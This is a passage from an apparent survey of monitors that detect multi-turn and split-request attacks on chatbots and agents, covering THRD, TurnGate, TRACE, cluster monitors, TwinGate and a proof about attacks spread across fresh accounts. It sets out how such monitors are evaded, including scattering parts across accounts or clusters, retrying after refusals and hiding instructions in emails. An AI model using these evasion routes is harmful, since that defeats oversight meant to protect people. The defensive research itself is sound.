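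The order of the questions doesn't affect the final total, and small talk between them adds nothing to it. But the payroll clerk would be blocked at the same point unless the chatbot gave authorised staff a larger budget. The method also requires knowing in advance what the secret is, which is possible for a salary table but not for every kind of harmful knowledge.

Estimating the leak is harder when answers are free text instead of database fields. NIMBUS uses a learned estimate that tends to be too low and can't exceed about 4.1 bits per answer. The paper therefore doesn't claim to enforce a guaranteed limit.

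Mishra and colleagues used a broader mix of signals. Their score gives fixed weights to how far the conversation has moved from its original topic (35%), how much sensitive information the answers have disclosed about people and organisations (45%), and whether the model is refusing less often than before (20%). They tested it on invented conversations, each with eight user messages so that length could not distinguish attacks from harmless conversations. Every attack had a harmless counterpart on a similar topic.

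Overall, the score did little better than guessing. Its *AUROC*, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, was 0.598, where 0.5 is chance. A threshold that caught 90% of attacks also flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. A language model that read the whole transcript separated the two groups perfectly.

The average hides large differences between types of attack. The fixed-weight score had an AUROC of 0.985 for split requests, but 0.159, much worse than chance, for attacks that gradually collect personal information. The score treated names as sensitive, and the harmless counterparts to those attacks contained more recognisable names than the attacks because they discussed famous people such as Marie Curie. The result for split requests is also less impressive than it looks, because in the researchers' sample template the user phrases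 the parts indirectly, for example as role-play, and finally asks the model to put them together. A careful attacker would combine the answers privately.

### Choosing the threshold from known attacks

Corll set the threshold of 0.7 by judgement. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) offer a method for choosing the threshold for any running score. The operator collects conversations in which someone attacked the model, marks where each attack succeeded, and picks the most lenient threshold that would have stopped enough of them before that point. With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold has to stop 55, which is one more than 90% of 60, to allow for the small sample. The method then guarantees at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack if the attack comes from the same mix as the sample.

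The guarantee doesn't protect harmless users. A filter that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it, so whether the filter is usable still depends on the quality of the score. With false refusals held to 5%, the researchers' best versions let between 3% and 13% of AI-written attacks succeed. With human-written attacks and real harmless conversations, 20% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary model and 47% against one they had told to comply more readily. Corll's recall was measured on synthetic attacks and might fall in a similar way on human-written ones.

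New attack methods also weaken the guarantee. When the researchers set thresholds using some attack strategies and tested them on others, the promised rate held in most cases but not all. Split requests are even harder to handle, because the test counts an attack as successful only if the model gives at least one forbidden answer. If every answer is harmless on its own, the method records no failure, even if the answers together give the user everything needed to cause harm.

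### THRD

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine a score for the latest message with a judgement of the whole history. One language-model prompt rates the current message R from 1 to 5. Another reads the conversation so far and decides whether it is heading somewhere harmful. A third checks whether the model's last answer might help with later harm. The system turns these two yes-or-no judgements into a history score H, then calculates:

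total = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

The system answers normally if the total is 2 or less, answers with safety restrictions if it is above 2 and up to 3.5, and refuses if it is higher. Suppose R is 2. If the history looks clean, H is 0, so the total is 2 and the user gets a normal answer. If H is 2, the total is 3.5 and the same message gets a restricted answer. The system also adds a penalty when the total has not fallen over three consecutive turns.

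The factor in front of H, which the paper calls a decay, reduces the influence of history as the current message gets more dangerous, because a message rated 5 should be refused whatever came before it. Older messages don't lose influence with age, since the history prompt covers all of them every time.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open models against automated attackers that adapt their plans over several messages. The stronger attacker's success rate on one set of harmful tasks fell from 100% to 4.0% for one model and from 86.7% to 1.6% for the other. Without the prompt that reads the history, the 1.6% rose to 26%. The researchers also tried seven versions of the formula against the weaker attacker, and its success rate stayed below 2% with all of them. But a defence that reads one message at a time had already held that attacker to about 3%, so a better formula could not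 have lowered the rate much further.

The whole process takes 15 to 22 seconds per message on a single graphics card, most of it spent reading the history. THRD also refuses everything after its first refusal, so a false alarm ends the conversation for a harmless user. This rule cut the attack success rate only from 5.2% to 1.6%. The researchers measured false refusals on single prompts, where THRD raised the rate by 2.8 percentage points for each model, so their results don't show how often it would end a long, legitimate conversation.

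Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, tested a simplified filter based on THRD. It reduced the attack success rate from 30% to 20% on 50 split requests and from 74% to 40% on 50 human-written attacks. It also refused 22% of harmless prompts. They left out the check on the model's answers, set the constants by hand and let older risk fade with time, which the original doesn't do. The results are therefore weak evidence about THRD itself, but they suggest that a decayed total is not very effective against split requests.

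Guida and colleagues blame the single score, arguing that averaging dilutes the one signal that reveals an attack. This applies to weighted averages but not to a plain sum or CUSUM, because later harmless messages leave those totals unchanged or lower them slowly. Their own filter uses a language model to separately judge the user's aim, any authority the user claims, the course of the conversation and the answer, and it blocks if any one verdict is bad. It let 2% of the split requests and 14% of the human-written attacks succeed, though the researchers had developed its prompts on conversations from the same test sets.

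## Judging the conversation as a whole

A monitor can give a language model all the messages so far and ask what they achieve together, instead of adding up scores. In Mishra and colleagues' small comparison, a model used this way far outperformed their running score.

A second reader can be useful even though the model that answers the user already has the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

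### One conversation, message by message

Suppose the salary chatbot has a monitor that reads only the user's messages. Each time a message arrives, the monitor adds it to a list of the earlier ones and puts the list into a fixed prompt. The prompt asks how likely it is that the requests, taken together, are meant to identify someone. The model replies with a number between 0 and 1, and the chatbot refuses if the number is above 0.5. The scores here are invented:

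| The new message asks for | Score for this message alone | Score for the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| the office for record 212 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| the dates of the company's holidays | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| the year of joining for record 212 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| the working hours for record 212 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The chatbot refuses the last request, although the four separate scores add up to only 0.16. The score for the list rises because three of the questions are about the same record and each one narrows down who it could describe. A sum of separate scores does not reflect that connection.

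The payroll clerk would get the same scores for the same questions. If the clerk had mentioned correcting someone's part-time hours, the monitor might be more lenient, but an attacker can write that sentence too.

### The sequential monitor

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call this design a sequential monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. To test it, they built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks that includes questions and tasks for AI agents. The agent part has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, each split into steps. A label on each harmful task marks the step at which the goal becomes achievable, and a flag counts as correct if the monitor raises it at or before that step.

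Without a monitor, 87% of split tasks succeeded against GPT-4o. A small monitor with a carefully worded prompt reached a 93% defence success rate. It outperformed o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in the same role, and the researchers reported that it cost 90% less and halved the delay. Mixing unrelated tasks into the sequence made the harmful goal harder to recognise, but their best monitor still performed well.

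Pramod and colleagues later repeated the test with newer models. They turned the agent tasks into full transcripts by having one model play both the agent and its tools. With false positives held to 10%, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful transcripts, and one given the transcript so far caught 96%. A monitor using one of Chen and colleagues' prompts, which leaves out the agent's messages, caught 94%. The original result therefore seems to hold for this dataset.

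A monitor without memory caught a surprisingly high 78%, probably partly because the agent does have a memory, so its current message can reveal what the earlier steps were for. In many transcripts, the agent also did something plainly harmful several requests before the labelled step. A monitor without memory would have much less evidence if every step of a split request were harmless.

### Stopping the answer that completes the task

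A monitor that reads only prompts cannot account for what the model's next answer will reveal. Suppose the first two answers about record 212 have left eight candidates, and the user then asks about working hours. Answering "part-time" identifies the person if only one of the eight works part-time, but not if four do, and the user's questions are the same in both cases.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate around this difference. It holds back each draft answer and reads it together with the conversation so far. Its target is the *closure turn*:

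closure turn = the first turn at which the conversation, including the draft answer, contains enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal

TurnGate should block the answer that completes the set and let everything before it through. The researchers acknowledge that the exact turn to block is debatable, because it depends on what the attacker already knows. For example, someone who already knows which office record 212 belongs to needs one fewer answer.

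TurnGate's training data covers 400 harmful and 400 harmless goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, with 20 conversations per goal, or 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations in total. For each harmful goal, an automated attacker questioned GPT-5.2 and backed up to try another route whenever GPT-5.2 refused or gave a useless answer. After each answer, a judge model decided whether the attacker had enough information to achieve the goal. The harmless conversations used much of the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones.

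TurnGate is a small model, Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters. It learned first from the labelled turns and then through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for passing answers before the closure turn and for blocking at that turn. Training penalized it for missing the closure turn, blocking a harmless conversation or blocking too early. The penalty for blocking early was smaller the closer the block was to the closure turn.

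These are the results on conversations built from goals that the monitor had not seen in training, in per cent:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 13.7 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.2, prompts only (sequential monitor) | 35.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 41.2 |
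| GPT-5.2, prompts and answers | 17.4 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one label per conversation | 39.1 | 62.9 | 28.2 | 8.9 |
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 17.7 |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time. The sequential monitor stopped 59%, compared with 93% on DecomposedHarm, and blocked more than a third of the harmless conversations. The harmless conversations here resemble the attacks much more closely than those in DecomposedHarm do. Shen and colleagues also gave the monitor one short prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues had tuned theirs, which may explain part of the drop.

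The early blocks matter less than they seem to, because refusing an attacker two turns too soon harms nobody, and the column for harmless conversations already shows how the same caution affects other users. The results in that column are more worrying, because each block ended the conversation and TurnGate blocked about one harmless conversation in six. The rate would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic, since most conversations don't involve chemistry or hacking.

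TurnGate did better when it was trained and tested on a single subject. On chemistry, it blocked 2.6% of harmless conversations and missed 11.8% of harmful ones. On cybersecurity, it blocked 7.1% of harmless conversations and missed 20.8% of harmful ones. A service that can tell which subject a conversation is about might therefore benefit from running a separate monitor for each subject.

TurnGate's advantage shrinks outside the subject it was trained on. After training on cybersecurity, it missed 41% of the harmful chemistry conversations and blocked 26% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2, prompted to work out the user's intention first, missed 54% of the harmful ones but blocked only 11% of the harmless ones. TurnGate ranks higher on the researchers' combined score, but an operator who cares about false alarms might well choose GPT-5.2.

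The researchers also let the attacker adapt to TurnGate's blocks. After one round of five attempts, 26% of attacks succeeded, and after five rounds, just under 68% did. The best alternative in that test let through about 77%. According to the project's website, *TurnGate* (2026), the monitor lowered the attack success rate in 10 of 12 categories on other public sets of harmful requests, by up to 45% for illegal goods. Malware and hacking was one of the two categories that didn't improve, which is odd because TurnGate had been trained on cybersecurity.

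Some of the harmful conversations may also be easier to catch than a request truly split into harmless parts. In the one example the paper prints, the user's last message openly mentions a phishing website. A filter that checked only that message could have caught it, although Qwen3Guard did not.

### Comparing an innocent and a hostile reading

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) use the same model to judge the conversation and answer the user. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write a hidden assessment before each answer. The assessment begins by listing any signs of manipulation from a fixed set of eleven, such as claiming authority, escalating gradually or splitting up a task.

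The model then makes the best case that the user is innocent and the best case that the user is hostile, and rates each from 1 to 10. The idea comes from intelligence analysis, where analysts write out competing explanations so that they don't settle on the first plausible one. Finally, the model gives the conversation a risk score that determines what it does:

| Risk score | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
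| 1 | harmless | answer fully |
| 2 | sensitive but harmless | answer fully |
| 3 | heading towards harm, but the current question is still answerable | answer in general terms |
| 4 | a disguised request for something harmful | decline |
| 5 | openly harmful | decline |

A skillfully split request will usually score no higher than 3, because a score of 4 requires that a helpful answer to the current question be harmful in itself. The attacker then gets general answers instead of a refusal, and Liao and colleagues' experiment suggests that several partial answers can still add up to something useful.

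Across seven automated attack methods, TRACE reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%. With STAIR, the next best defence, the rate was 31.4%. An attack counts as successful only when the model produces harmful content, so these figures are better evidence of how well TRACE resists gradual persuasion than of how well it resists a user who combines harmless answers in private.

Much of the work went into avoiding false refusals. The final version answered 93.0% of a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 93.2% for the original model. STAIR fully answered only 44.1%. Miah and colleagues also trained a variant with a simpler reward and without the 600 sensitive but harmless conversations they had written for training. This variant cut the success rate of one attack method from 90.8% to 0.8%, while the final version cut it to 20.8%. However, the variant refused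 36.7% of the same harmless prompts.

All these refusal rates come from single prompts. TRACE found almost no signs of manipulation in harmless conversations, but the tests didn't measure how often it would refuse a harmless user in the middle of a long, sensitive conversation.

### Full history or a summary

A summary takes less time to read and less space to store, but whoever writes it has to decide what matters before the last part of the request arrives. In the salary example, a summary written after two questions might include only that the user looked up some staff records, and omit that both questions were about record 212.

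The evidence mostly favours keeping the full text. Shen and colleagues had a small model summarise each conversation and gave the summary to Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard missed slightly more attacks with the summary than with the conversation itself (81.5% against 78.8%) and blocked more harmless conversations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined the internal activations of several models instead of their verdicts. Harmful and harmless conversations were generally easier to tell apart when the model had the full history than when the history was removed or compressed into one message.

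Quotations work better than summaries. Pramod and colleagues had one model pick out suspicious passages and another score only those. This method caught 93% of harmful transcripts, compared with 96% for the monitor that read everything. But the first model still reads the whole conversation each time, so the method saves little reading.

OpenAI uses short safety summaries to give ChatGPT relevant context in sensitive conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistake in a summary affects every later answer that relies on it, and the user may never find out why the answers changed.

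### Prompts only, or answers too

TurnGate's results don't settle how much reading the answers helps, because Shen and colleagues compared a trained monitor that reads them with untrained monitors that don't. In their table, GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks with the answers (79%) than without them (41%), but it was given a different question in each case. One was whether the current exchange produced harmful content, and the other was what the user's requests could achieve together. The second question also made the monitor stricter with harmless users. The wording of the question probably matters at least as much as the amount of text the monitor reads.

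Guida and colleagues switched parts of one system on and off, which gives a cleaner comparison. On 50 split requests, the checks that run before the model answers blocked 54% before any harm, the check on the answer alone blocked 60%, and all of them together blocked 78%. Against attacks that escalate step by step, the early checks were almost enough by themselves, blocking 96%. A check on the answer helps more against split requests because the harmful content often appears only in the answer.

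Operators of agents have another reason to look beyond the user's prompts, since an email or web page the agent reads may contain hostile instructions. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, a monitor that assessed the purpose of the tasks did no better than chance at spotting agents that had followed such instructions. When it assessed the agent's current action instead, it was almost perfect and lost very little accuracy on split tasks.

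### Every turn or selected turns

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks spread over several messages, points out that a monitor can read everything so far without waiting for the conversation to end. Running it at every turn is the safest choice, but several systems skip some turns to save computation. Guida and colleagues' check for escalation skips the first message because there is no history to compare it with. Ma and colleagues check an answer only if the risk is medium, if a risky message follows a clean history, or if the conversation has gone on for some time. They run this check after sending the answer, reasoning that one slightly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation.

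That argument is weakest for the last part of a split request, because the user already has the answer that completes the set. Letting a lightweight filter choose which turns get the full check is also risky. Constitutional Classifiers++ saves most of its computation this way, but the parts of a well-split request are the messages that such a filter scores as harmless. An operator could instead run the full check every few turns and whenever the user returns to an earlier subject, regardless of the filter's scores.

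### Small or large monitors

With the same prompt, larger models are better sequential monitors. In Shen and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B stopped 17% of harmful conversations and blocked 10% of harmless ones, a difference of 7 points. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 24 points. But training mattered more than size. TurnGate uses the same 4-billion-parameter model as Qwen3-4B, and its difference was 66 points. The researchers also tried models of up to 16 billion parameters and saw no significant gain, though they describe this search as shallow.

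A small trained monitor is therefore a good choice for a service that knows which harms it is looking for and has examples of them. TurnGate's results outside its training subject suggest that a larger model with written instructions may be safer for unfamiliar harms.

### Cost, delay and privacy

Rereading the whole conversation at every turn can take a lot of compute. Suppose a conversation has 20 exchanges, each with a 50-token question and a 450-token answer. A filter that reads each exchange once processes 10,000 tokens, while a monitor that starts from the beginning at every turn processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000. Reading only the questions reduces the monitor's total to 10,500. A monitor can also avoid most of the rereading by reusing its intermediate results, as Anthropic's self-assessment does. The extra compute is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, at least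 for small monitors.

Delay is harder to avoid. Users normally see an answer appear word by word, but TurnGate can't judge a draft until the model has finished it. Shen and colleagues say that their monitor adds negligible delay, which is plausible for a small model that outputs a single token. The user still has to wait for the whole draft. TRACE writes an average of 251 tokens of assessment per turn in harmless conversations and 521 during attacks. At 50 tokens a second, a user in a harmless conversation would wait about 5 seconds for the first word of each answer. Guida and colleagues' system makes three or four model calls per turn, one after another. A service could limit these delays by running the prompt check while the model writes, and holding back the answer only in conversations that already look doubtful.

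The privacy objection depends on where the monitor runs. The chatbot already has to process the earlier messages to answer, so a monitor on the same system that keeps no records reveals little more to the company. Users lose more privacy if the company sends conversations to an outside supplier, stores them for longer or shows flagged conversations to staff. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as surveillance of users and therefore treat false alarms as an ethical question. Shen and colleagues recommend limits on storage and access, as well as consent.

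### Suspicion left over from an innocent topic

A monitor that takes earlier messages into account may block a harmless conversation because its subject is sensitive. Shen and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking, including communities, family networks and gaps in border enforcement. Qwen3Guard blocked the first question, the sequential monitor blocked the second, and GPT-5.2, which had access to the answers, blocked the third. Only TurnGate let the user finish. The researchers attribute the sequential monitor's block to the build-up of trafficking-related words, and reacting to such a build-up is the typical mistake of a monitor with memory.

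Monitors can also flag a conversation even though the agent refused the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues made transcripts in which the agent declines as soon as the user's request turns harmful, so no harm follows. With most of the models they tried, monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. A company may want to know about such users, but blocking the conversation prevents no harm, and someone who asked a clumsy question would lose the rest of their work.

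TRACE helps by rating both the hostile and the innocent reading. When the hostile reading scored 5 or 6 out of 10, the model moved from declining to answering as the innocent reading's score rose from 2 to 8. With only a hostility score, it would have had to treat all those users alike.

Another remedy is to ask users what they are trying to do. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that can let an answer through, add a caution, ask about the user's purpose, limit the detail, steer the conversation elsewhere or refuse. In the paper's worked example, it intervenes on the two turns about covert surveillance but not on the three legitimate ones. Answering a question takes an honest user a few seconds, but it also lets an attacker invent a reason, so the monitor should treat the reply as weak evidence unless the service can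 check it.

If a monitor reads only one conversation at a time, starting a new conversation clears the history it uses. Users who feel unfairly suspected can do this, but an attacker can also do it after every question.

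## Requests spread over several accounts

A service can link a user's separate conversations through their account. This is worth doing because splitting a harmful task across conversations can make it more likely to succeed. In *Magnet*, attempts at two harmful test tasks across nine models succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new conversation.

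Magnet's detector tracks the capabilities that each user has obtained across conversations. Experts list in advance the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After every conversation, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks the listed capabilities that the user obtained. The detector flags a user who has collected a set share of any list. On 336 test cases, it caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% when the same language model judged each conversation separately. About 95% of the flags were correct with either method.

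For salary record 212, such a checklist would have three boxes, one for each question. A user who asks all three from one account ticks every box, however many conversations that takes. If each question comes from a different account, the service has three checklists with one tick each. Magnet's test assumes that attackers stick to one account.

### Linking accounts through their details

*Magnet* suggests linking accounts through things harder to multiply than user names, such as payment methods, IP addresses, login tokens and device fingerprints (browser and computer details that together identify a device). Anthropic has used some of these. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's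 answers. In one of the three campaigns, the accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also used IP addresses and request metadata to trace the campaigns, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity.

The case is good evidence that a service can uncover large networks of accounts, but weaker evidence that it can detect split requests, which may involve very few messages. The distillation campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, many of them using close variations of the same prompt. A harmful task with seven parts needs only seven messages, so there may be no pattern in the timing or wording. Anthropic caught one campaign while it was still running, but that was after millions of exchanges, long after a split request would have been finished.

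Linking accounts can also combine requests from different people. Colleagues share an office network, and families share a credit card. Anthropic describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A monitor that treated those accounts as one user would have combined many strangers' requests, and some combinations would have looked like attacks.

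### Looking for suspicious clusters

The content of the requests might connect them even if account details don't. Brown and colleagues tested this with an attack in which a supervising model knows the whole task and gives narrow pieces of it to separate agents. The supervisor, an open model called gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the hard security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% with the help of GPT-5.2 agents. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor detected nearly every attack that was split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those split across separate agents.

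Their own monitor compares requests from all users as they arrive:

1. A small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor adds the request to the cluster with the most similar list, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
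3. The monitor adds up the *k* highest scores in the cluster and compares the total with a threshold. It also requires *k* earlier requests above a minimum score.
4. If the cluster passes both tests, a second judge reads its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from, and decides whether to refuse the current request.

A request that looks very suspicious by itself also goes to the second judge. This judge is instructed to weigh evidence from several sessions more heavily than repetition within one.

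Suppose *k* is 3 and the threshold is 1.2. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.40. The total is 1.25, so the second judge reads them together, although a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have passed all three. If a popular harmless topic has 10,000 requests that each score 0.02, its three highest scores total 0.06, whereas a plain sum would be 200. Very large harmless clusters can still exceed the threshold, because a few of 10,000 requests will probably get high scores by accident.

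The three questions about record 212 score 0.05 each and add up to 0.15, so they never reach the second judge. Like the running totals for single conversations, this total works only if the parts look at least somewhat suspicious.

### How much the clusters help

Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

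| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmless conversations refused | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 2.72% | 75.0% |
| 10 | With clusters | 2.35% to 3.09% | 81.1% to 87.2% |
| 100 | Standard | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | With clusters | 1.47% | 65.8% |
| 100 | Standard | 9.01% | 85.0% |
| 100 | With clusters | 4.30% | 85.0% |

The clusters helped in both settings, by as much as 12 percentage points with the lighter traffic and about 11 with the heavier. Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. This is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly because the false-positive rates differ. Real services also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

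The last two rows may matter more to an operator, because the clusters halved the false refusals needed to catch 85% of attacks. But in a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, a false refusal rate of 1.47% still means refusing about 400 of them, so the monitor would be more suitable for choosing conversations to review than for blocking them.

The monitor with clusters also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters because an attack caught late may already have produced most of what the attacker wanted. Part of that improvement comes from the higher recall, since the researchers counted a missed attack as running to its end.

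The extra delay is negligible for about 99% of requests. Most requests need only a score and a comparison with the cluster centres, which is much faster than comparing each one with every earlier request. The few that go to the second judge wait longer.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that a single attack could be scattered across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to consult several related clusters and remove duplicates. They were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. They acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

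### Matching requests that don't look alike

Clustering by meaning works if the parts of an attack resemble each other, as they may when they share a target. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise parts that serve the same harmful goal even if their subjects differ. The model learned to place the parts of each harmful goal close together and harmless requests away from them. TwinGate uses no account data. It blocks a new request that is close enough to any earlier one, from anyone. If a second model finds that the request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its decision on that earlier request.

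TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of split requests while blocking under 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came after an average of 1.65 requests, so an attacker typically got one or two answers. These results are impressive for a system that doesn't use account information. However, the harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and chats, and the researchers didn't design them to cover the same topics as the attacks. The test therefore doesn't show how often TwinGate would block an innocent person who needs an answer to one of the parts.

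TwinGate also has to store everyone's requests in some form. A graphics card with 40 GB of memory holds about 6 million requests, so it would fill up in about an hour at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests a second. By merging similar entries, the researchers could keep only a quarter as many with little loss. They note that keeping such records indefinitely would violate privacy principles.

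### Who combines the answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, led by Bowen Sun, who also led the work on TwinGate, explains why this approach has a limit. Suppose three accounts ask the salary chatbot one question each about record 212. They may belong to three payroll clerks doing separate jobs, or to one person who will put the answers together. In both cases, the service receives the same words from the same accounts at the same times, so its monitor will treat the clerks and the snooper alike, whatever rule it follows.

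Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for any monitor that works only from the service's own record of requests, however much computing power it has. Draft answers, classifier scores and the model's internal activations don't help, because the service computes them all from that record. Even perfect knowledge of what each answer enables doesn't help, because the record doesn't show who combines the answers outside the service.

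The monitor can still stop attacks by refusing some of the parts to everyone. To work out the cost, the researchers use *matched harmless requests*, which ask for the same thing as a part of an attack but come from people who won't combine it with the rest. If an attacker gets one attempt at each part and the attacker's requests look no different from the matched ones, the lowest achievable attack success rate is:

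attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of matched harmless requests that the service is willing to refuse. D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every harmful task. The service can stop a task by refusing one necessary part, so it should pick the part that the fewest harmless users want. D is the sum, over all the tasks, of the number of matched harmless requests for that part.

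Suppose one harmful task has three parts, and harmless users ask for them 10, 20 and 50 times. D is 10. Refusing the first part to everyone stops the attack but also refuses 10 harmless requests. If the service will accept only 5 harmless refusals on average, it can toss a coin and refuse that part to everyone on heads. The attack then succeeds half the time, which matches the formula.

In the researchers' data, 91 harmful programming tasks have 365 parts and 11,393 matched harmless requests. Reducing the attack success rate to zero requires refusing 1,998 of the matched requests (D), which is 17.54% of them, or about 22 per task. If only 1% are refused, B is about 114 and the attack success rate is 1 − 114/1,998, or 94%.

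The 94% applies to whichever task the service protects least. If the goal is average protection across tasks, the service can start with the tasks that take the fewest refusals to stop, and stopping a quarter of the tasks means refusing 2.23% of the matched requests. The service can also refuse fewer requests if several tasks need the same part, because one refusal then disrupts all of them. When 80% of the parts were shared, stopping every task meant refusing 13.41% of the matched requests.

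Whether a 17.54% refusal rate is too high depends on how common the matched requests are. In one of the researchers' simulations, these requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic. Refusing 17.54% of them would affect about 0.01% of all harmless requests, a smaller share than some existing filters block. Sun and colleagues object that this kind of averaging makes a monitor's large burden look small. The objection has merit, because the monitor would repeatedly refuse the people whose work involves those parts. The 17.54% figure is also based on just 91 tasks and on the assumption that the service knows exactly which requests supply which parts.

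### Recognisable users and repeated attempts

The chatbot would refuse far fewer harmless requests if it could recognise harmless users. A payroll department might look up office locations every month from the same few accounts. The chatbot could refuse the first such request from an unfamiliar group of accounts and allow later ones once the group is familiar. An attacker who uses a new account for each part would be refused every time.

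In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tried, all the harmless requests for a part came from one stable group. The service could then stop every attack by refusing about 0.80% of the matched requests, or one per task. If every harmless user also arrived through a new account, the share it had to refuse rose back to 17.54%. The researchers also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes. With 1% of matched requests refused, the median attack success rate was 80%, and most groupings fell between 36% and 91%.

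This advantage disappears if people can try again after a refusal. In the most favourable arrangement, with refusals still held to 1%, the attack success rate rose from zero after one attempt to 37.09% after two and 92.10% after sixteen. To stop a persistent attacker, the service has to refuse every attempt, and it can't do that without also repeatedly refusing harmless users who try again.

The result depends partly on what the service counts. If it counts harmless users who never get an answer, rather than counting refusals, the formula no longer depends on the number of attempts. A service that regards sixteen refusals to one person as hardly worse than one refusal could therefore keep more of its protection. But refusals also give attackers information. In simulations, attackers who learned from refusals had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who didn't. The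 service doesn't learn as much, because it can't tell from a refusal whether the person it stopped was an attacker.

### Testing real monitors

Sun and colleagues also tested working monitors, using the 91 tasks to train, tune and evaluate them. They wrote the matched requests with language models, set them in harmless contexts, and kept only those whose answers passed the same software tests as the corresponding part of the attack. A monitor was acceptable if it refused no more than 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. These are some of the results on the 21 tasks reserved for the final evaluation, with one attempt per part:

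| Monitor | Attack success | Matched requests refused | Unrelated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier reading one request at a time | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clusters with a second judge | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cumulative monitor | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Judge given descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Perfect record of parts, all users pooled | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

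The cumulative monitor, adapted from the sequential monitor in the previous section, had the lowest attack success rate of the ordinary monitors that stayed within both limits. The formula gives about 96% for the same share of matched refusals, but for the least protected task rather than the average. On 11 unfamiliar families of tasks, the cumulative monitor reduced attack success to 2.54%, but it did so by refusing 65% of the matched requests.

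For the last row of the table, the researchers gave a monitor correct information about which part each request supplied. With one record for all users, it stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of the matched requests. With a separate record for each group of linked accounts, it refused no harmless requests but stopped no attacks that used fresh accounts.

The 100% result for the cluster monitor is weak evidence against Brown and colleagues' design. Sun and colleagues built their own version with a judge of only 2 billion parameters, and the setting they chose to stay within the limits blocked nothing. The language-model judges also received only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests opened with background text longer than that, so the excerpt rarely included the actual question.

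TwinGate had a similar problem because it processed only 64 tokens of each request, and requests were typically longer than 1,000. A repaired version with a longer input still blocked nothing within the limits. In the original version, settings that kept matched refusals under 1% blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. This gives some reason to doubt that TwinGate's low false-positive rate would hold for other traffic. The proof doesn't depend on any of these monitors.

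### Why both results can hold

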